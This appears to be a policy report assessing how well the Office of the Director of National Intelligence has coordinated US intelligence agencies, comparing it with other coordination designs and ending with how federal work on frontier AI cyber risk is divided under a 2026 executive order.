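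In October the New York Times reported that he wanted to return ODNI to its traditional work, including coordination among the 18 agencies. *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026), which summarises the Times's findings, reports that he had disbanded a team Gabbard set up to declassify old files and had stopped a plan to turn an office into a private dining room.

By 6 November the new intelligence chief was asking some of the staff to come back. NBC News, quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026), said he had so far concentrated on detailees ODNI had sent home. The reversal may be small, since there are no public figures for how many people he approached or how many agreed.

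Trump, meanwhile, had put Clayton in charge of the AI task force in October. In November he also made him acting head of the White House cyber office, Isenstadt and Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*. Clayton therefore has more of the president's confidence than Blair or Gabbard seem to have had in their last months, though he has perhaps half the staff that Gabbard started with.

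## Do the agencies work together better because of the office?

The agencies share information about terrorism much more freely than they did in 2001, and the Director's office deserves part of the credit. There is less public evidence about their work on other subjects, and most of it comes from people who ran the office or helped build it. Investigators closely studied one failure, a plot to blow up an airliner in December 2009. They found that the National Counterterrorism Center, the part of the office meant to prevent a repeat of the 2001 attacks, could have put the relevant reports together but had made nobody responsible for following every threat.

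### Why the effect is hard to measure

Suppose the FBI arrests a man in 2010 because of something the NSA overheard. The public may never learn of it, since an announcement could show other suspects how the government listens. Even if the story comes out, it does not show that the Director's office helped, because the two agencies might have cooperated anyway.

The agencies had several reasons to cooperate besides the office. In October 2001 Congress removed legal barriers between intelligence and law enforcement. Intelligence budgets grew, so agencies had less need to fight over money. In Iraq and Afghanistan, officers from many agencies worked side by side. Blair told senators in 2011 that more than half of intelligence officers had joined since the attacks, and that these younger officers were more willing to share. It is hard to tell how much the office itself contributed, because there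 is no identical intelligence community without a Director to compare with.

Some observers give these other changes most of the credit. *Intelligence Reform After 10 Years* (UT News, 2015) attributes the decade's successes against al-Qaeda largely to steps the agencies took on their own right after the attacks. An essay published by Southern Methodist University credits a change in policy, arguing that American leaders were unfocused and avoided risk before 2001 but were willing afterwards to spend lives and money on destroying al-Qaeda. Both explanations fit the timing. Michael Leiter, a former director of the Counterterrorism Center and a strong supporter of the reform, concedes in the CIA's journal that some improvement would have come without the 2004 Act.

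Good evidence of integration would show agencies doing something together that they did not do before. For example:

- An analyst gets another agency's report in time to use it.
- Several agencies write an assessment that none of them could have written alone.
- The Director takes money from a low-priority programme and spends it on a higher priority, although the agency that loses the money objects.

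Numbers of directives, meetings and joint duty credits are weak evidence of better cooperation, because an agency can produce all of these without changing how it works. Whether an attack succeeds can depend on luck, so a year without a major attack is also weak evidence, and one successful attack would not prove that the reform had failed.

The 2009 essay in The American Interest proposed that the Director test his powers by using them fully until January 2013, forcing agencies to accept unpopular decisions on budgets and failing projects. If that did not work, Congress would know that he needed stronger powers. No Director has really done this. Blair came close when he claimed the right to choose his representatives abroad, but the White House overruled him, so the dispute tested his political support more than his legal powers. It therefore remains unclear how far the Director's powers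 are too weak and how far Directors have been too cautious in using them.

### The inspector general's report of 2008

*Critical Intelligence Community Management Challenges*, a November 2008 report by ODNI's inspector general, Edward Maguire, describes the Director's main problems. Maguire drew on inspections and audits from across the intelligence community and on two rounds of interviews that the Director had requested. Inspectors general look for faults, so the report is not a balanced account, but Maguire worked inside the office and could see things hidden from outsiders.

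Most of the people his staff interviewed, including many senior officials, could not clearly explain what ODNI was for. Agencies complained that different parts of it sent them duplicate tasks or conflicting messages. More than 20 draft directives were waiting for approval, some for over two years. ODNI's own offices fought over jurisdiction. Between 2006 and 2007, the number of ODNI employees who said they were satisfied with their leaders' policies and practices fell by 13 percent.

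Maguire also found that most analysts still got much of their information through personal contacts, especially when it came from the most secret programmes. If another agency refused an analyst's request, the analyst had nowhere to appeal. Maguire's office had recommended remedies in early 2007, and that March the Director ordered his staff to carry out all of them by July. Sixteen months after that deadline, the staff had not fully carried out any of them. One unfinished item was Directive 501 on sharing reports, which came out two months later.

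Much of this had little to do with the Director's limited powers. He could have finished a directive and explained to his own staff what their job was without command of the NSA or a change in the law.

Other problems did come from the lack of command. Maguire wrote that agencies faced few consequences, if any, for refusing to collaborate. Some had concluded that the Director needed the consent of the intelligence community's largest members to manage it, but Maguire thought they had misread the 2004 Act. In January 2006 ODNI had asked the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security to sign an agreement on their roles in fusion centres, where federal and local officials pool information about threats. Almost three years later, they still had not signed it.

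Maguire also listed some improvements, which show how hard it is to assign credit. ODNI built A-Space, the online workspace for analysts, and the agencies introduced a common identity badge. But in 2003, two years before the Director's office opened, the CIA had already developed another of the improvements, its system for sending sensitive reports from human sources to analysts' desks.

Maguire also found that most of the intelligence community could not yet produce financial statements that would pass an audit. ODNI hoped that six of the community's largest organisations, including ODNI itself, would manage it by 2012. Until then, even the Director would have had trouble checking whether agencies had spent their money on his priorities.

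### The bomb on Flight 253

On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to set off a bomb on a Northwest Airlines flight from Amsterdam as it descended into Detroit with 289 passengers on board. The device caught fire but did not explode, and the crew restrained him. In a summary of its own review, the White House (2010) acknowledged that the intelligence community knew of him but that he was not on the terrorist watchlist.

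Abdulmutallab's father had told American officials that he was worried about his son, and embassy staff in Nigeria recommended putting the young man on the No Fly list. Officials at the CIA and the Counterterrorism Center decided they did not have enough evidence against him and entered him only in the Center's general database, which did not stop him from flying. The State Department's search missed his valid American visa because someone had left one letter out of his name and the software did not allow for spelling mistakes.

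The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) identifies 14 points of failure. The committee held hearings, obtained documents from seven organisations, and approved the report unanimously. Only a summary is public.

| Where | Number | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 5 | Sent reports to only some of its own offices; held back a key report until after the attack; searched too few databases; did not connect what it had |
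| Counterterrorism Center | 2 | Analysts did not connect the reports; the watchlisting office did no further research |
| NSA | 2 | Did not pursue chances to collect more; did not nominate him for the database because it had identified him only in part |
| State Department | 1 | Did not revoke his visa |
| FBI | 1 | A wrongly configured computer account kept an analyst from reports the FBI held |
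| Several agencies, or analysts the summary does not place | 3 | Applied the watchlist standard too rigidly; did not connect partial clues about his identity; concentrated on threats inside Yemen |

The CIA's own lapses are the largest group, as they were among the missed opportunities before the 2001 attacks. Both times, the CIA's director had full command of the people involved. A more powerful Director of National Intelligence could not have made a CIA office search the right database, though he might have made sure that the software could search several at once.

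The findings about the Center are more damaging to the reform, because Congress had given the Center the main responsibility for bringing together everything the government knew about terrorism. The committee concluded that the Center's staff had the duty and the ability to connect the reports, but that the Center was poorly organised for the job. It had too few analysts and had not assigned any of them to follow every threat that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen posed to the United States. Its watchlisting office processed the names it received without looking for more information about them.

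The Center told the committee that no organisation had sole responsibility for piecing the intelligence together, or "accountability for failing to do so". The head of the CIA's clandestine operations had told the 9/11 Commission much the same about the two hijackers who landed in Los Angeles.

Senators Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, two Republicans who had taken part in Congress's inquiry into the 2001 attacks, objected strongly to the Center's answer. They thought it useful for several agencies to study the same threats, since one might notice what another had missed, but they wanted one agency to be ultimately responsible. The Center's daily threat report covered only the most serious plots, and no single office there examined the rest, which would have included Abdulmutallab's.

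### Was it a failure to share?

Blair told Congress that the agencies had collected and shared the intelligence this time, unlike in 2001, but had failed to understand it. Thomas Kean and Lee Hamilton, who had led the 9/11 Commission, said much the same in their testimony, according to ASIS International's *9-11 Commission Co-Chairs* (2010). All three had an interest in this answer, because Blair was responsible for the agencies, and Kean and Hamilton had recommended the reform meant to make the agencies share intelligence.

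Blair's description is right about the Center but too generous about the rest of the intelligence community. Although Chambliss and Burr disagreed with him, they supported his account by finding that both the CIA and the Center had access to all the relevant reports. But the FBI analyst could not open some of the reports, and the CIA had not sent a key one to officers who followed Yemen at other agencies.

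Blair also appointed his own review panel. John McLaughlin, the former acting Director of Central Intelligence, led it with a former FBI official, a scientist from Google and ODNI's civil liberties officer. They consulted about 300 people. The Intelligence Community Review Panel's *Report to the Director of National Intelligence* (2010) objects to the phrase "connect the dots" because the few clues about Abdulmutallab lay among thousands of messages a day. The Senate committee admitted that the connections were easier to see afterwards. Even so, the panel thought analysts could have found them.

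McLaughlin's panel warned against judging the whole system by one case, just as investigators do not condemn an entire industry after one plane crash. Its four members were reviewing the work of people they knew well, and one of them worked for ODNI. But the warning is sensible, and the panel still criticized the system. It found that watchlisting had improved greatly since 2001 but that nobody was responsible for a case from start to finish, and that people at each step assumed someone else had done the thorough check. The panel expected similar cases to follow, so it clearly thought the problem went beyond one man.

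The Center may also have needed more money. The Congressional Research Service noted that in the week before the attack, Blair and Leiter were discussing how to share out a $30 million cut in ODNI's funding. The cut cannot have caused the failure if they were still deciding where it would fall, but the Center was already short of analysts.

The agencies shared much more information than they had in January 2000, when the CIA knew that Khalid al Mihdhar had an American visa and did not tell the FBI. In 2009 the embassy's warning about Abdulmutallab reached the Center, which created a record for him. The reform had also given the Center's analysts access to the rest of the information, but neither the Director nor the head of the Center had made anyone responsible for looking it up.

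### The five-year review

In June 2010 Richard Best, a non-partisan researcher at the Congressional Research Service, reviewed the office's first five years. He had no obvious stake in the answer, but he relied on public documents, press reports and other people's arguments. He noted that nobody had systematically evaluated how ODNI worked internally, and he therefore set out competing views without choosing between them.

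The favourable view came largely from a fact sheet Blair issued in April 2010. Its examples included confirming the purpose of a secret Iranian uranium enrichment plant near Qum, and disrupting several threats to the United States by combining foreign and domestic intelligence. ODNI had also helped pay for about 80 new technologies, including an identification system that led to the capture of hundreds of people in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Horn of Africa. The last example is the most useful because it is something ODNI itself did. Best's summary of the other two does not show what the office added to what the agencies would have done anyway.

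However, Best cited a press account of a study by the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers. The board reportedly found that the 2004 Act's ambiguities, and the first three Directors' different approaches to the job, had fuelled turf wars. It wanted a smaller, stronger ODNI.

Patrick Neary, ODNI's director of strategy, described in *The State of Intelligence Reform, 2009* (2010) a widespread feeling among intelligence professionals that reform was more apparent than real. ODNI had inherited many of its people from the old Director of Central Intelligence's management staff, who were used to helping agencies cooperate when the agencies wanted to. Neary thought they could not bring unwilling agencies together. His criticism is more credible than an outside opponent's because he was criticising his own employer.

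Best offered a third possibility, that the agencies' cultures were changing slowly and that five years was too soon to judge. This was reasonable in 2010, but it is hard to disprove, because supporters can answer any failure by asking for more time. It is a much weaker defence after two decades. Unfortunately, the early years are the best documented. In 2024 the chair of the CIA journal's editorial board was still asking for articles on how ODNI had changed over the previous ten years.

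### What the bin Laden raid proves

In May 2011, American special forces killed Osama bin Laden in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Leiter calls the operation the most prominent success of joint work in counterterrorism. People from several agencies had combined different methods to find him, and they kept working together during the raid.

Blair, who had left office a year earlier, testified to the Senate later that month. He praised the operation but drew only a limited conclusion from it, because Bin Laden was the government's most urgent target, the objective was clear, and the country's leaders were paying full attention. He wanted agencies to work this well on ordinary problems too.

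The agencies had already cooperated in an emergency before the reform, when they shared information freely during the millennium alert of 1999. The chain of command also weakens the case for crediting the Director. Blair believed the raid was a covert action, and in 2009 the White House had refused to put him in the chain of command for such actions. The office may have helped in ways that remain secret, but the raid is better evidence of the effect of presidential attention than of the Director's.

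Blair's evidence about ordinary work was mixed. When he became Director in 2009, several of the teams assigned to a particular country or problem were working well, but many were struggling. Some subjects, including important ones, had no team. The teams' managers usually needed his personal help to get information, staff or money from the agencies.

Blair saw much better cooperation in the field. At one forward base, an NSA officer overheard people preparing to kill an American in a restaurant. The American was a CIA officer on her way there to recruit a source, and a quick telephone call saved her life. Blair thought officers abroad cooperated better than those in Washington because people in danger had no patience for bureaucratic obstacles, and he did not credit ODNI.

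Blair's strongest claim for the office concerned Afghanistan, where the government had to build a dense network of collection systems, communications and intelligence centres from nothing. ODNI coordinated the plan, got the White House budget office and Congress to approve the money, and pressed the agencies to share more with civilian teams and allies. Blair said some of the improvements would not have happened without the Director's authority. This is plausible, because the Director's budget power is meant for funding things that many agencies need. But Blair was describing his own work, and the senators had no independent study to compare with his account.

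Blair called the 2004 Act incomplete and asked the senators to support a powerful Director with a strong staff. He had lost his fights with the CIA and had an interest in blaming the law and the White House. His testimony also needs fact-checking. He said the government learned Abdulmutallab's identity only when Abdulmutallab attempted his attack, although the Center had already entered him in its database.

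### The founders and the sceptics

In 2024, Hayden and colleagues, who include the first two Directors, wrote that Congress had struck an "awkward but practical" balance among the people the reform affected. They thought the results were mixed, but that the agencies had undoubtedly become more willing to accept the Director's leadership.

In their experience, the system works when the Director is skilful and has the president's support. President Bush told McConnell to attend every morning intelligence briefing in the Oval Office, because officials would notice if he was the first to arrive and the last to leave. When agencies resisted the new version of Executive Order 12333, Bush called a meeting of the National Security Council and said he wanted it finished promptly, and the resistance faded. These stories support the claim that the president's backing matters, but give less support to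 the idea that the office can integrate the agencies by itself.

The former officials saw the clearest change in the president's daily briefing and the community's joint assessments, to which analysts from more agencies now contribute regularly. This is relevant evidence because agencies have to work together to produce these documents. Outsiders can't measure how large the change was, since the documents are secret and they can't count each agency's contributions by year. The former officials also admitted that their preference for consensus had delayed reforms and given agencies more chances to challenge the Director. This admission is easier to believe than their praise because it reflects badly on them.

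Much of what the public knows about the office's early years comes from the same issue of the CIA's journal. According to its foreword, the contributors were generally advocates of the reform, and the issue has no articles by critics. The issue also has little about the effect on intelligence collection or the clashes between ODNI and the CIA. Some contributors were frank about particular failures, such as the two former CIA officials who doubted that joint duty had achieved much. But the collection as a whole probably makes the office look better than it was.

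Richard Posner, a federal judge, opposed the reform from the start. In his 2005 book *Preventing Surprise Attacks*, which the Hoover Institution summarised, he traced the reform's faults to the 9/11 Commission's analysis, the only analysis behind the law. In remarks in OODA Loop's *Via AEI*, he predicted that the reorganisation would "amount to rather little". He argued that a new layer above the agencies would delay and distort both the information going up and the orders coming down, and would start new turf fights.

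Posner was an outsider and called his prediction a guess, but parts of it were accurate. Maguire found conflicting instructions, long delays and turf fights, and Leiter described constant battles between the Center and the CIA's counterterrorism unit. But Posner seems to have been wrong that so little would change, because the Center gave analysts access to far more information than any agency had offered them before.

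Critics still attack the design. In The Contrarian's *An Open Letter to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard*, a former intelligence professional calls the Center "redundant from the start" and cites unclear mandates and overlapping responsibilities. Chambliss and Burr had defended some overlap as a safeguard. The overlap did not help in December 2009, when the CIA and the Center both missed the same plot, but one case is not enough to judge how often a second look has worked.

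The Bulwark's *Tulsi Gabbard's Office Shouldn't Exist* criticizes Congress for designing ODNI "around a person rather than a mission". That fairly describes much of the office, but not the Center, which has a single mission and the best evidence of results of any part of ODNI.

### Which claims hold up

People with opposing interests agree that agencies share more about terrorism than they did in 2001, so the claim is well supported. McLaughlin's panel praised the progress on watchlisting. Chambliss and Burr, who were attacking the Center, described it as the only intelligence agency with access to every intelligence database and to law enforcement information. They probably overstated its access, since Leiter remembers some CIA and FBI files being hard to get, but he too thought the Center had more access than anyone else.

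The office's share of the credit is harder to establish, but there is some evidence for it. The Center is part of ODNI, and Congress gave the Center the job of keeping the shared database of suspects. The CIA's earlier version of the Center had not overcome the rivalry between agencies. But the Center could have operated without a Director of National Intelligence above it, so its success does not justify everything else the office does.

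The evidence that ODNI managed itself badly in its first years is also strong, because it comes from the office's own inspector general and from staff interviews. It is much less certain whether its management later improved.

Several other claims rest mainly on insiders' testimony, including that analysis improved, that agencies came to accept the Director's leadership, and that ODNI made a large difference in Afghanistan. These insiders know more than anyone outside, and some volunteered damaging facts. But most were describing their own achievements, and the records needed to check their accounts are classified.

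Public evidence is not enough to determine whether the office prevented any particular attack, or how much money Directors moved to shared priorities over agencies' objections. There is also little public evidence of how well the agencies now work together on China, Russia or Iran, where success is less visible than an arrest.

The staff cuts of 2025 and 2026 could provide part of the missing comparison. If joint assessments now take longer, or agencies refuse more of each other's requests for reports, that would suggest the office had been doing something useful. If nothing changed, Senator Cotton's argument for a much smaller staff would look stronger. Congress's intelligence committees could ask the agencies for these figures, but would have to interpret them carefully, because the cuts fell unevenly across the office and politics probably influenced some of the dismissals.

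## Would a merger, a command or a White House office have worked better?

Every Director has had similarly limited powers, so the office's record cannot show whether those limits caused its problems. Congress has tried other approaches elsewhere. It merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, gave military commanders authority over forces from every service, and set up one White House office to review drug budgets and another to advise on cybersecurity. The military approach has probably worked best, but it was used inside a department that already had one secretary in charge. The merger has taken decades to complete, and both White House offices have less power than the Director.

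### Merging 22 agencies

Before 2003 a suspicious cargo ship could involve three departments. The Coast Guard, then part of the Transportation Department, might stop the ship. The Treasury's Customs Service would search the cargo, and the Justice Department's immigration service would question the crew. After the 2001 attacks Congress put all three agencies and 19 others under a secretary of homeland security with line authority over them. The FBI and the CIA stayed out, so the merger did not join the agencies that had lost track of Mihdhar and Hazmi.

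GAO, Congress's auditor, put the new Department of Homeland Security on its list of high-risk federal programmes in January 2003. Currie (2025), in *Department of Homeland Security*, says that several of the 22 agencies brought serious management problems with them. According to the trade publication HSToday, GAO saw considerable progress towards a single department in 2013 and narrowed its concern to purchasing, computing, finance and staffing. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2021) reports that the department had met three of the five criteria for leaving the list. It remained on the list in 2025 because of its computer and financial systems.

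Auditors accepted the department's accounts every year from 2013 to 2024, but they did not approve the internal controls meant to keep the figures reliable in any of those years. The department hopes to get that approval by November 2029, more than 26 years after it opened. Its disaster agency alone uses six systems for finance and purchasing. MeriTalk reported that a project to combine the department's personnel systems, begun in 2003, had still not met its goals more than two decades later.

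These findings are about management and do not show whether the merger made the country safer. The department is also not unusually bad at fixing its faults. Currie counted 459 GAO recommendations that it had not fully carried out, but it had carried out 84 percent of the recommendations GAO made four years earlier, compared with 70 percent for the government as a whole.

A merger also leaves boundaries between the merged department and every agency outside it. In 2020 GAO recommended that Homeland Security and the health department share more information about children who cross the border without a parent. Five years later, Currie told Congress that the two departments had still not finished an agreement. More than 30 federal bodies are involved in disaster recovery, and Homeland Security contains only some of them.

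Congress did not merge its committees when it merged agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission counted 88 committees and subcommittees that called the department's leaders to appear. The House has since given one committee authority over "overall homeland security policy" and the department's management, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Report 118-967*. Other committees kept their authority over parts of the department, such as the Coast Guard. A secretary can give the Coast Guard orders, but its officers and supporters can still take their objections to a committee that knew them long before the merger. Clapper, who had far less authority than a secretary, had the same trouble with the defense appropriations subcommittees.

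### Giving one commander all the forces

In April 1980 eight American servicemen died in a failed attempt to rescue hostages in Iran. The mission used Army soldiers, Navy helicopters flown mostly by Marines, and Air Force transport planes, but the units had never rehearsed the whole operation together. When the United States invaded Grenada in 1983, some Army units could not reach Navy ships by radio. Regional commanders already existed, but the units under them answered largely to their own services.

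The Goldwater–Nichols Act of 1986 gave the combatant commanders authority over all forces assigned to them, regardless of service. A commander could organise those forces, decide who reported to whom and suspend a subordinate. Orders ran from the president through the secretary of defense to the commander, and the service chiefs were outside that chain.

The services still recruited, trained and equipped the troops, and kept most of the money. A regional commander therefore has nearly the opposite of the Director's powers. He can order an Air Force squadron to fly tomorrow but has little say over which aircraft the Air Force buys. The Director influences what the NSA can buy in two years' time but cannot direct its daily operations.

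Supporters of the Act point to the 1991 Gulf War, in which Schwarzkopf led forces from all the services under a single plan. The war is good evidence that the chain of command worked, but weaker evidence that it caused the victory, since the coalition had months to prepare and much better equipment than Iraq. Schwarzkopf complained of poor support from the national intelligence agencies, which he did not command. His complaint fits the case for command, although he would have had the same problem with any agency left outside his authority.

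Congress also tied promotion to joint service, a rule the Director later copied for civilians. The Congressional Research Service's *Goldwater-Nichols and the Evolution of Officer Joint Professional Military Education (JPME)* describes the career system built around it, with joint schools and an official list of joint posts. GAO's *Military Personnel* (2002) credits the Pentagon with real progress but found that it relied on waivers to comply with the law and had failed to collect consistent data on that progress. In fiscal 2001, fifteen years after the Act, the Pentagon filled 311 of its 808 most important joint posts with people who were not joint specialists, the worst figure up to then, according to GAO's *Military Personnel* (2003).

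GAO later found that ODNI was not measuring the progress of its own joint duty programme either. The Pentagon struggled with joint duty even though its secretary could give orders to every service, so the Director's lack of command cannot be the whole reason that civilian joint duty disappointed people.

### Refusing a budget

In 1988 Congress created the Office of National Drug Control Policy to lead federal work on illegal drugs, which was spread across departments as different as Education and Defense. Its director, often called the drug czar, has no authority to command those departments. He writes a national strategy, and each year the agencies send him the drug-related part of their budget requests. If he thinks a request is enough to carry out the strategy, he certifies it. If not, he must say what would make it adequate, and by law the agency must make those changes before it sends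 the request to the White House budget office (OMB).

The drug office has rarely refused an agency's budget, but the exact number of refusals is unclear. Its officials said it had happened only once, to the Defense Department's budget for fiscal 1999, according to GAO's *Office of National Drug Control Policy* (2011). But GAO's *Drug Control* (1993) had already reported two other refusals, which makes at least three, and several cases in which an agency raised its request after a threat. The officials in 2011 may not have counted requests that agencies corrected later, or may not have remembered the earlier refusals.

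GAO's *Drug Control* (1999) follows four agencies through the fiscal 1999 budget, in millions of dollars:

| Agency | Autumn request | Drug office's decision | President's proposal | Final amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Enforcement Administration | 1,309 | Certified | 1,255 | 1,299 |
| Customs Service | 773 | Certified | 673 | 956 |
| Drug treatment and prevention agency | 1,438, then 1,630 | Certified after the increase | 1,360 | 1,481 |
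| Defense Department | 809 | Refused; wanted 950 | 883 | 937 |

The drug office wanted Defense to spend $141 million more, over half of it on reducing coca production in the Andes. The secretary of defense called the sum excessive and said his department could not spend more in the Andes until Congress gave it new legal authority. He also said it would struggle to spend more than the $12 million already planned for Mexico. The drug office refused certification on 6 November 1997, told Congress, and appealed to OMB. In December Defense agreed to add about $75 million.

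Only Defense, of the four, sent Congress a larger proposal than its autumn request, so the refusal may have helped. But Defense had warned in September that its figure was preliminary and might rise. Congress later brought the total close to what the drug office had wanted, partly with emergency money. The drug office deserves only some of the credit, because it had opposed a related law that authorised more drug spending, calling the law micromanagement.

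Certification can make a department ask for more money, but it does not bind the officials who decide what the president will propose. In the treatment agency's case, the drug office drafted a refusal letter, and the health department responded by adding about $192 million to the request. The drug office certified the new request about a week later, but OMB then cut it to $1,360 million, less than the agency had originally asked for.

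In 1999 the drug office had other powers that it hardly used. It could issue notices directing how agencies spent drug money, but had never done so. Agencies needed its approval for larger changes to their drug spending, and its officials could not remember rejecting one. It could transfer up to 3 percent of an agency's drug money to another agency if both agreed, but it never had. The officials told GAO that even recommending such a transfer could damage their relations with the agencies.

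Those relations were already poor at some departments. In 1993 GAO heard complaints about conflict with the drug office in 24 of 28 interviews at the Education, Justice and health departments. Defense officials did not complain, possibly because they had been sending in their budget so late that the drug office had little chance to change it. By 2011 agencies were more positive. Five of the six that GAO questioned thought the process was at least somewhat effective at identifying priorities, though five also said that their departments or OMB influenced those priorities.

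Presidents have varied in how much they wanted from the office. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed cutting the office's staff from 112 to 25, yet the office's director was in the Cabinet from that year until 2009. Sacco and Finklea (2021) note in *Office of National Drug Control Policy* that the office published no strategy in 2017 or 2018, although the law then required one every year. These facts are weak evidence about drug use, which depends on far more than federal budgets.

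### Advising on cybersecurity

George W. Bush appointed a White House coordinator for cybersecurity, and Obama kept the post. The first Trump administration abolished it in 2018. Congress responded in 2021 by creating the Office of the National Cyber Director in law, so that a president could no longer drop it alone. The cyber director advises the president and oversees the national cyber strategy, but most of the director's powers depend on the president's own.

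Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, thinks the office has struggled with the first big test of this design. His *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (2026) examines how the White House reacted in spring 2026 to AI models that were good at hacking, such as Anthropic's Mythos. He cites press reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed for an executive order because he thought Sean Cairncross, the cyber director, was moving too slowly. Trump withdrew the order hours before he was due to sign it, and nobody had warned Cairncross. The withdrawal reportedly followed a call from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser.

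But nobody had warned Bessent either, and he leads one of the most powerful federal departments. A stronger cyber office might have fared no better against a president who changed his mind that late. Cairncross had also reportedly opposed a more aggressive response, so the withdrawal may have suited him. Frazier himself reports that several people expected Cairncross to lead the next steps, and Cairncross was still responsible for carrying out the cyber strategy. Frazier's article is a good account of one confused decision, but it relies on anonymous officials and covers only a small part of the office's work.

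Frazier also blames the office's resources. It had 85 staff and faced a proposed budget cut of $3 million, and Cairncross had no technical background. Frazier wants Congress to give the director "primary responsibility" for cyber strategy, as it did for the US trade representative, whose post began in 1962 as a much weaker White House position. That example is encouraging because Congress strengthened the post over almost two decades. However, the trade representative also conducts negotiations himself, while the cyber director mostly has to persuade other people to act, and new wording in a statute would not change that. Clayton's appointment as acting cyber director joined the office to a stronger post without changing the office's powers.

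### Five designs side by side

| Design | Command | Money | Careers | Access to the president | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director of National Intelligence | Own staff only | Decides the main budget request; can move small sums without consent | Joint duty before senior rank | Main intelligence adviser by law; varies in practice | More sharing on terrorism; little public evidence on other subjects |
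| Secretary of homeland security | All the merged agencies | Prepares one budget for the department | Mostly under the secretary | Cabinet member | One department, but with management systems still unfinished after 20 years |
| Regional military commanders | All forces assigned to them | Little; the services keep most of it | Joint service before general or admiral, with waivers | Through the secretary of defense | Clear command in war; slower progress on careers |
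| Drug office | None | Judges whether requests are adequate | None | In the Cabinet from 1993 to 2009 | Changed some requests, with less effect on final budgets |
| National cyber director | None | Advice | None | White House office; depends on the president | Too early to judge; not clearly leading on AI in spring 2026 |

Command looks most useful when people from several organisations have to act together quickly. It does less to fix problems with computers, careers or budgets, which troubled Homeland Security and the Pentagon even though each had a secretary in charge. Of the three coordinators, the Director has the most control over money. The drug office can tell an agency to request more, while the Director decides what the intelligence agencies request and can later take some of their money away. This suggests that Congress gave the Director more power than critics of the office tend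 to admit.

The president matters in every row of the table, though least for the military commanders, who don't have to win authority over their forces again in each dispute. Hadley and colleagues think the president could best strengthen the Director by assigning him specific tasks and making clear that OMB will give great weight to his advice on money and people. The drug office's experience supports their point about OMB, since the office's threat persuaded the health department but OMB then cut the money anyway.

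Five cases cannot prove much more than this, partly because Congress did not hand out powers at random. It gave command to officers in a profession already used to following orders, and weaker powers to coordinators whose work crossed several departments. In the Director's case, it chose weaker powers because the Pentagon and its allies fought hard against stronger ones. Strong departments may therefore cause both the weak powers and the poor cooperation, in which case a coordinator with more power might have met just as much resistance.

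Timing also distorts the comparison, because Congress usually reorganises agencies after a disaster, when results are likely to improve whatever it does. The Goldwater–Nichols Act changed the chain of command and officers' career paths at the same time, so nobody can say how much each change contributed to victory in the Gulf War. The results of a short war are also easier to judge than those of decades of drug policy. The table leaves out offices that presidents closed, including the cyber coordinator's, so it makes White House offices look more durable than they are.

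Comparing the same office at different times avoids some of these problems, because its legal powers and opponents change less. McConnell secured a revised executive order when Bush told the agencies he wanted it done, and Blair lost the dispute over station chiefs when Obama's White House sided with the CIA. The two disputes concerned different issues, but they are better evidence that presidential support matters than any comparison between the Director and a general.

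## Who coordinates federal work on frontier AI risk now?

President Trump gave the job of coordinating federal work on frontier AI risk to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, but most of the agencies that do the work do not report to him. The NSA judges how well AI models can hack, the Commerce Department has testing agreements with AI companies, and the Treasury and Homeland Security have other tasks. Two directives that Trump signed in June 2026 divide up the work on hacking in some detail. Neither makes any official responsible for loss of control in general, which is the risk that a model acts against people's intentions and they cannot stop it.

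### What each body can do

Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide from an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices, describes more than a dozen bodies with some part in the work. These matter most:

| Body | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| NSA (Defense) | Assess models' hacking ability; protect classified and military networks | Expertise mostly in one kind of risk |
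| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (Commerce) | Test models for hacking, biological and other security risks | Depends on voluntary agreements with developers |
| Treasury | Bring banks together, share warnings and coordinate responses to attacks on the financial system | Little part in AI policy before 2026 |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA (Homeland Security) | Order civilian agencies to secure their networks; advise the operators of critical infrastructure | Lost about a third of its staff in a year |
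| Energy Department and its 17 laboratories | Run models on classified supercomputers; supply experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | No task in the June executive order |
| White House offices | Draft policy, review agencies' work and bring them together | Influence shifts quickly and informally |

None of these powers lets an agency stop an American company from releasing a model in the United States. Commerce has a stronger tool outside CAISI in export controls, which it used in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to a particular frontier model. Until then, its controls on AI had mostly covered chips and the machines that make them.

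The Treasury's prominence is new. Treasury Secretary Bessent convened the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos. Horizon found little public information about which Treasury office would do the work.

Inside the White House, the main figures in June were Susie Wiles, the chief of staff; Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; and the National Cyber Director, whose office reportedly led much of the drafting of the executive order. The National Security Council, which traditionally coordinates departments on such problems, was less central.

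### The executive order, step by step

Suppose a company is training a model that it expects to be very good at finding flaws in software. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order of 2 June, sets out a process for such a model:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA build a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of how well models can hack. They had 60 days, until 1 August by the count in Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. They must consult Commerce, the science adviser and the chief of staff, who takes part through the National Cyber Director.
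2. The company can ask the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model", one whose hacking ability passes a threshold.
3. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and other Defense officials.
4. If the model passes the threshold, the company can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
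5. The company and the government choose those partners together. A bank or a power company might then use the model to find and fix its own weaknesses before attackers have anything as good.

The third step is loosely worded. The NSA's director clearly sets the threshold, and Horizon reads the order as also letting him decide whether each model passes it. He does not have to consult Commerce on either decision.

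The 30 days in the fourth step come before a model's release to trusted partners. GovExec (2026) described the step as a 30-day review before public release, but officials could see a model earlier than that description suggests.

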